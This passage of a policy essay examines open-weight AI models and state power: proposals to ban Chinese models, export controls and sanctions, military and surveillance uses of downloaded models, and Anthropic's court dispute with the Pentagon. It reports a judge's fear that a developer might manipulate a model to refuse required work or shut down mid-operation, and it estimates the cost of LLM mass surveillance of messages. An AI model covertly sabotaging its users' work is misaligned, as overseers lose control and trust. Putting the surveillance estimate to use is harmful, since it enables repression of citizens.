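Anthropic did not sign. On 27 July Dario Amodei replied that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not make anyone safer, because the people most likely to misuse them "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He proposed three other measures:

- Governments should keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, and stop smuggling.
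- They should deter industrial-scale distillation.
- All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should undergo mandatory safety testing before release.

Amodei discussed state power more directly than the signatories did. His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would use AI to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people, perhaps with a secret model that nobody else could download. But he wanted to keep the technology from such a government, not give its citizens a counterweight. Chip controls cannot protect Americans from their own government, because most of the world's AI chips are in the United States.

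If Amodei's proposals worked, they would probably leave citizens with fewer and weaker open models. Chip controls would slow Chinese training, and Amodei says distillation brings Chinese laboratories to within a few months of the American frontier. Anthropic has already acted against distillation on its own, and according to Zhou it said in October that new defences had cut by 90 to 99% the amount of Claude's reasoning that others could extract. Safety testing could stop the release of a dangerous open model, but American law cannot require it of a company that publishes in China. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and would need Beijing's agreement, which he thinks possible for biological weapons.

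Critics accused Anthropic of protecting its business. David Sacks wrote that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to "eliminate their open-source competition", and a source told Axios that those laboratories or their allies brought the administration an idea for a ban every three to five months. The source did not say which ones. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that Amodei admitted a ban would shield companies like his from competition. He still opposed a ban in public, which counts against the simplest version of the charge. But a crackdown on distillation would also help Anthropic by holding back some of its cheapest rivals.

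Both sides stood to gain from their positions, so their arguments matter more than their motives. Amodei's objection to a ban is persuasive. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, cites attacks on several South Korean banks that autumn, in which the intruder reportedly used a hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Barring Airbnb from using Qwen would not have prevented those attacks. The letter is weaker on testing. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, calls for mandatory tests of Chinese models on the same terms as any others, which is compatible with the case against a ban.

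### Where a government can intervene

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a model is released, but only if they target the right chokepoints. To restrict the use of Moonshot's K3 in the United States, for example, a government could act against the developer, the download site, the cloud host, the supply of chips, a business that uses the model, or an individual user.

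Washington has much more power over American developers than over Chinese ones. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced an export control on the weights of some advanced closed models. The law firm King & Spalding explains that the control excluded open-weight models and closed models trained with fewer than 10^26 calculations. According to an article in Tech Policy Press, open-weight models were excluded because nobody can contain weights once they are public. The bureau does not currently enforce the control. A stricter rule would make developers check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model. It would bind Meta but not stop Moonshot from publishing in Beijing, and Just Security warns that it would destroy the core of open access.

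The Entity List would also do less than Axios suggests when it says a listing would effectively cut off American access to a company's models. The list restricts what people send to a company, not the public files they download from it. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, under its former name, Zhipu, but it went on publishing models, and Hugging Face used one of them to investigate the July attack.

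Financial sanctions could go further by forbidding Americans to deal with Moonshot. K3's licence requires large hosts to make an agreement with the company, so sanctions could leave the biggest American clouds with no lawful way to sell K3, even without a rule against the model itself. Moonshot's defenders could cite an exemption for "informational materials" in American sanctions law, which helped TikTok in court in 2020, but whether it covers weights is untested. The Chinese government has the most direct power over Moonshot, and Uren reports that it was considering its own export limits.

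Hugging Face is an American company and would have to obey an order to remove Chinese models. Congress used a similar method against the Chinese-owned video app TikTok in a 2024 law that threatened app stores and hosting companies with fines but did not penalise users. The Supreme Court upheld the law. People could still get K3 from a foreign site or from each other. At 100 megabits a second, its 1.56 terabytes would take about 35 hours to download, and the files would fit on a two-terabyte disk. A determined person could manage that, but far fewer people would have a copy.

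A ban would probably have the most effect if it applied to cloud hosts, because most people can use K3 only through one. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the market, have valuable government contracts and would be easy to inspect. The order that the White House considered in 2025 could have acted as a ban without mentioning one, because no host could honestly guarantee that a model with billions of weights was secure. Stout, who opposes the current export controls, thinks that companies providing access to models are often best placed to deal with misuse. Small foreign hosts would be harder to reach, though the government could block payments to them.

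A government can restrict large models by controlling the chips that run or train them. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) describes the Commerce Department's rule of 16 November on remote access to advanced American chips. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia and some other countries now have to identify their end users. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from training models on rented chips, so it threatens the supply of future open models more than the use of K3. Americans may still buy servers, but if the government placed the same duty on domestic data centres, it could find out who was renting 16 chips at a time.

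Companies are easy to discourage from using Chinese models because they have customers, lawyers and public reputations. A software firm that sells the same product to federal agencies and private customers would probably remove a banned model from both versions. The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that experts expected the DeepSeek order to have this sort of effect. One of Axios' sources described procurement rules, threats and public pressure as "slower and more durable" than a ban.

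Deciding when a model stops being Chinese is harder. Thomson Reuters says it has substantially retrained the version of Qwen it runs on its own infrastructure. The Senate's section 1651 would cover models substantially derived from a restricted one, including by fine-tuning or compression. Officials would then have to establish where a renamed model came from, and the House Homeland Security Committee found that much business use of Chinese models was already hard to track. The committee compares the problem with the Huawei equipment that Congress paid $5 billion to remove from American networks, and says models would be harder to find.

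In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of Chinese AI, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. The bill has not become law. The government has usually avoided punishing users in such cases. When the Commerce Department banned sales and updates of the Russian antivirus program Kaspersky in 2024, it said people who kept using it would face no penalty. To enforce a ban on possessing weights, police would have to search private computers for files that anyone can rename. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* calls an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce. That is true of copies on private disks, but a ban on commercial hosting would be easier to enforce.

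### Laws that protect the right to compute

The First Amendment might limit some of these measures, as the encryption cases suggested. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but says that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. The White House also gave open models some political protection in August. Its framework for testing new models before release explicitly does not restrict open models that are already public, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). But the framework is voluntary, and officials were still negotiating separately over Chinese models.

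As written, Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 goes further. It covers the private ownership and lawful use of "computational resources", a term broad enough to include hardware, software and machine learning. If a government restriction on using these resources infringes people's rights to property or free expression, it must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. This resembles the strictest test that American courts apply to limits on constitutional rights. If a Montana city banned running open models at home, residents could use the act to demand strong evidence that the ban was needed.

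The act would not protect Montana's residents from a valid federal ban on K3, because federal law overrides state law. It also does not require cloud companies to host a model or shops to sell chips. Even within Montana, its protection is fragile because a later legislature can repeal it or make an exception. In 2023, Montana's legislators voted to ban TikTok, though a federal judge blocked that law before it took effect.

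### Keeping a copy and being able to use it

A government could stop nearly everyone from using K3 even if it left private copies alone. Running the model requires a hosting company or expensive servers, and a ban on hosting would remove the cheaper option. Blocking download sites would make newer models harder to get, so even people who could run K3 themselves would have an increasingly outdated model.

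Models small enough to run on a home computer are much harder to take away, because the government would have to enter homes or disable ordinary machines. The claim that open models give citizens independence is therefore strongest for the models furthest behind the frontier.

Legality matters most to the groups that might act on citizens' behalf. A newspaper, university or clinic could hide a copy of a banned model but could not easily use it, because staff would know and auditors or insurers might ask about it. Even if criminals ignored a ban, it could stop a local newspaper from using K3 to examine police records while the police kept using an approved hosted model.

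Open weights made it harder for the government to act quickly. Officials removed Fable 5 within hours by sending one letter, but more than four months after K3's launch they had not restricted its private use. This was partly because weights are technically difficult to recall, but a ban would also have hurt hundreds of American companies, which had the money and influence to oppose it. If American open models became good enough to replace the Chinese ones, many of those companies would have less reason to defend people's access to K3.

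## Governments as users of open models

Police forces, armies and censors can download open-weight models as easily as newspapers can. The balance claim, that wide access helps citizens most, therefore has to hold when governments use the models, as well as when private attackers and defenders like those in the Hugging Face case do. Most of the evidence about governments comes from China, and it is patchy. A different kind of evidence comes from the United States, where in 2026 a developer refused to let the Pentagon use a closed model for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons.

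### What governments have done with downloaded models

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from the army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT on an early Llama model. They fine-tuned it on about 100,000 military dialogues to process intelligence and answer questions from people planning operations. They wrote that it outperformed some models about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they had measured this or say whether the army used it. Reuters also found a paper on using Llama to help police analyse large amounts of data.

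ChatBIT is good evidence that Meta could not keep an army away from its model, because the researchers used Llama even though Meta's use policy prohibited military work. But it does little to show that Llama made the Chinese army stronger. The model had only 13 billion weights and was already out of date, and Meta pointed out that the 100,000 dialogues used to train ChatBIT are very few compared with the trillions of tokens in ordinary training.

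Within days, Meta announced that American defence and security agencies, and contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir, could use Llama for purposes its policy otherwise forbade. Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, introduced Defense Llama, a version fine-tuned for military planning. This case is not in doubt because the companies announced it themselves, but their announcements don't show how much anyone used the models or whether they helped. Meta's permission mattered to American agencies because they have lawyers and auditors, but the Chinese researchers had gone ahead without it.

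OpenAI described a clearer threat to citizens in a February 2025 report. A group of users, probably in China, was developing a tool to collect posts about protests in Western countries from sites such as X and Facebook and report them to the Chinese authorities. The tool appeared to run at least partly on Llama. OpenAI learned of it only because the developers also used ChatGPT to fix the tool's code and write sales pitches for it. OpenAI closed their accounts, but nobody could withdraw their copy of Llama. The code and sales material are good evidence of what the developers intended, but weaker evidence that Chinese officials received the reports, because sellers have reason to exaggerate a product's success.

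Later evidence has the same limits. Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen Chinese army tenders that year had mentioned DeepSeek's models, and that the state arms maker Norinco had advertised a self-driving military vehicle that used them. Tenders and advertisements show plans to buy or sell systems, but they don't establish that the systems work in combat. DeepSeek is a Chinese company, so the army could probably have obtained its models even if the weights had been private.

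In March 2025 TechCrunch described a leaked database of 133,000 texts for a language model to check for politically sensitive content. One was a Chinese idiom about monkeys scattering when a tree falls. It can hint at a leader losing power, and a keyword filter would probably miss it. The leak is strong evidence that somebody was building a better censorship tool. But nobody identified the builder or the model, so we can learn little from it about open weights in particular.

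These cases show that soldiers, police researchers and surveillance contractors adapt open models when they can. None of them measures how much the models added to what a government could already do.

### What Anthropic refused to allow

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon's terms allowed uses that the public's terms did not, including offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited only a few uses, including mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets by themselves. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those on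 mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Dario Amodei gave the Pentagon separate reasons for restricting Claude's use in weapons and in surveillance. He wrote that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons, given how grave a mistake could be. He objected to the word "lawful" in the case of surveillance because AI made it possible to monitor Americans in ways that existing law was not written to address. An agency can lawfully buy or collect a great deal of information about people, but in the past it could not afford to have somebody read it all.

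On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon or its partners. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats rested on conflicting premises, that Claude was too dangerous to use and that the government could not do without it.

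Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company, including those unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed in early March. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and the company estimated it could lose billions of dollars in revenue that year.

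### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She struck down the designation made under one of the laws, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She also said the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked.

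A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law on 25 September, by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought it reasonable to fear that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's concern that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered necessary. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

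On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises Anthropic's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as unresolved in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has overturned panels that sided with the president's administration in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work.

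### How strong a check a refusal is

Anthropic did not host the Pentagon's copy of Claude, so it could not have switched the model off if the Pentagon broke the rules, although people often describe the dispute as if it could. Once it had supplied a model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it also could not alter the model or see what officials asked. If officials had used Claude to monitor millions of Americans, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from the newspapers. The restrictions were what Brooks calls a parchment guarantee, except that this time the customer had made the promise to the provider.

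Anthropic could withhold its consent and its next model. Engineers have to replace Claude with a newly trained version because they cannot update it piece by piece like ordinary software. An agency that loses its supplier is therefore left with an ageing model. An agency without the weights may also need the developer's help to change how a model behaves. In 2025, when a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the agency had to rely on Anthropic and its partners to fix the problem.

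One company's refusal of government terms achieves little if its competitors accept them. Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* reports that Google and xAI accepted the "all lawful uses" terms and removed some restrictions from their models. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the ban on Anthropic and said it had kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked message to his staff. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) cites a contract document that described models with "minimal refusal rates", though the Pentagon says no active contract contains the phrase. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that by September the Pentagon was giving three million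 staff access to ChatGPT and xAI's Grok.

The refusal still made the government's demand public, which the Pentagon could not undo by changing suppliers. Americans learned that their defence department wanted no contractual limit on surveillance beyond existing law, and a judge examined the record. An agency that downloads a model needs no one's permission, so nobody outside the agency has a chance to object.

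### A model with no terms to negotiate

OpenAI had already published models that an agency could use in this way. In August 2025 it released the weights of two gpt-oss models under the Apache licence, with a usage policy whose only condition is that users obey the law. Six months before Hegseth's ultimatum, anyone could download an American model on the terms he would demand for Claude. The larger version, with 117 billion weights, runs on one 80-gigabyte chip, so an agency can use it in a secure building with no internet connection.

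CSET's *OpenAI's Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025) relays a WIRED report that military contractors and the armed forces were interested in gpt-oss because they could run it offline and customise it. One contractor, EdgeRunner AI, fine-tuned the smaller version on 1.6 million records drawn from military documents, without having to negotiate with OpenAI. EdgeRunner reported that the resulting model matched GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading hosted model, on most of its tests of military tasks. EdgeRunner wrote those tests and sells the model, so the result needs independent confirmation.

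Grogan (2026) argues more generally in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that open models give states more control than closed ones, because a government that holds the weights does not depend on a vendor's policies, finances or staff. The Pentagon's January strategy memo had asked for models "free from usage policy constraints", as quoted by longform.social. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in the Washington case, argued that a vendor's ability to withhold or alter technology is a risk even if the vendor means no harm. This is the withdrawal claim applied to the state as a customer. Advocates cannot use open weights to free citizens from a developer's control without also freeing the Pentagon, because both can use the same weights.

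The Pentagon's conduct suggests that Grogan overstates how far open models could replace Claude. Most measurements put open models several months behind the frontier, though he assumes they have reached it. Hegseth could have downloaded gpt-oss for free, yet he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and threatened to use the law to take it. News reports cited in Judge Lin's ruling indicate that the NSA began using Claude Mythos in April, while the government was still defending the designation in court. Officials evidently wanted the best model and needed a company's cooperation to get it.

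A company can restrain a government by refusing to supply a better model, but only until an open model catches up. By June, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 had roughly matched the hacking ability of the Claude model of February, when the dispute came to a head. American agencies have reasons to avoid a Chinese model, but a government without those reasons would have had to wait only about four months for comparable ability without Anthropic's restrictions.

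### Do strong states need open weights?

The main reason to think that withholding weights does little to protect people from a powerful government is that the government can have its own models built. In Anthropic's July statement on open weights, Amodei wrote that the most dangerous model might be one that a Chinese laboratory trained in secret for the army's drones and the Ministry of State Security. Whether other Chinese models were open would make no difference to that danger. China has capable developers, and its 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to assist the security services, so a Chinese company has little chance of refusing as Anthropic did.

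Foreign companies can still refuse requests from Chinese officials, but the officials have alternatives. In February 2026 OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. The model refused. The user later returned with a progress report suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

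The American government is also strong enough to train a model or compel a company to supply one, but doing so would be slower and more public. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, and if he had, Anthropic could have challenged him in court. A developer's refusal is therefore most useful in a country where the government wants a private company's technology and the courts can protect the company. Even there, the protection is uncertain, as the two rulings show.

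Ball and Lambert draw a different lesson from the dispute. In their March discussion for Interconnects, Lambert mentioned the worry that the Pentagon could take an open model and use it for anything, but thought it a little clichéd. Ball was more concerned that the government could reach people through any company they did business with. He said foreign officials already feared that an American president angry with Brazil, for example, might turn off public services that ran on American closed models. The attack on Anthropic would increase that fear and give American companies a similar one. He said anyone who cared only about open source should hope for a broad designation, though he strongly opposed it himself.

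The dispute supports the withdrawal claim, though Anthropic did not give in. Its competitors accepted broader terms, and some of its customers began looking for other suppliers because a contract with Anthropic had become a liability. In June, however, the company complied when the Commerce Department restricted two of its models. Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026) notes that the company's relations with parts of the government had been improving shortly before. Someone who relies on a hosted model therefore depends on the company's willingness to resist government pressure as well as on its honesty.

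Ball and Lambert explain why citizens need a model that a government cannot take away, but their argument does not resolve the concern that the government can use that model against citizens. Publishing Claude's weights would have protected Anthropic's customers from the ban, and it would also have given the Pentagon everything Hegseth demanded.

### Weak states and the cost of reading everyone's messages

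Open weights matter more to governments that cannot train their own models. A small dictatorship has no power over Anthropic or OpenAI, which can close its accounts. It could buy a closed system from a foreign supplier, as governments have bought spyware, but the supplier could raise the price or stop providing updates. With a downloaded model, its security service can work without relying on a supplier.

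The service would not need a frontier model. Suppose it wanted to check 100 million messages a day for signs of dissent, at 200 tokens each including the instructions. The smaller gpt-oss model uses 3.6 billion weights per token and needs about two calculations per weight, so a day's messages would take about 1.4 × 10^20 calculations. At the chip speed assumed earlier for training Apertus, four chips could do this for about $430 a day at September's rental price. At ten seconds per message, the same work would take about 35,000 people working eight hours a day.

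This estimate covers only the cost of reading the messages. The full cost might be ten times higher, and the model would flag many innocent people. Governments could already search messages with keywords and simpler software before language models existed. Still, a shortage of trustworthy staff used to limit how closely a poor state could watch its people, and a free model removes much of that limit.

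In surveillance, an open model helps citizens less than it helps governments. A government has more compute, everyone's records to put into the model, staff to act on the answers, and the legal power to search homes and make arrests. A dissident with a copy of the model can ask it questions in private or reword a post until it gets past a filter like the government's, but cannot use it to read the security service's messages.

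In other contests, citizens could gain more from open models than governments do. A journalist who uses a model to search leaked or published government accounts, for example, may find corruption that officials already knew about. This works best where the law requires officials to publish records and protects the people who examine them. The argument that open models balance state power is therefore stronger for countries whose governments are already under some restraint than for those where citizens most need protection.

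Weak democratic states also benefit, because a downloaded model would remove the fear that Ball described in Brazil's case. But no outside company could then refuse their officials' requests.

Developers cannot prevent cheap surveillance by keeping their next model private, because people have already downloaded models good enough to read messages. Limits on which records officials may collect and search would cover both open and closed models, as Europe's ban on social scoring does. Amodei thought American law lacked limits of this kind. A dictatorship is unlikely to adopt them, so its citizens would do better to encrypt their messages, which would leave the security service with less text to analyze.
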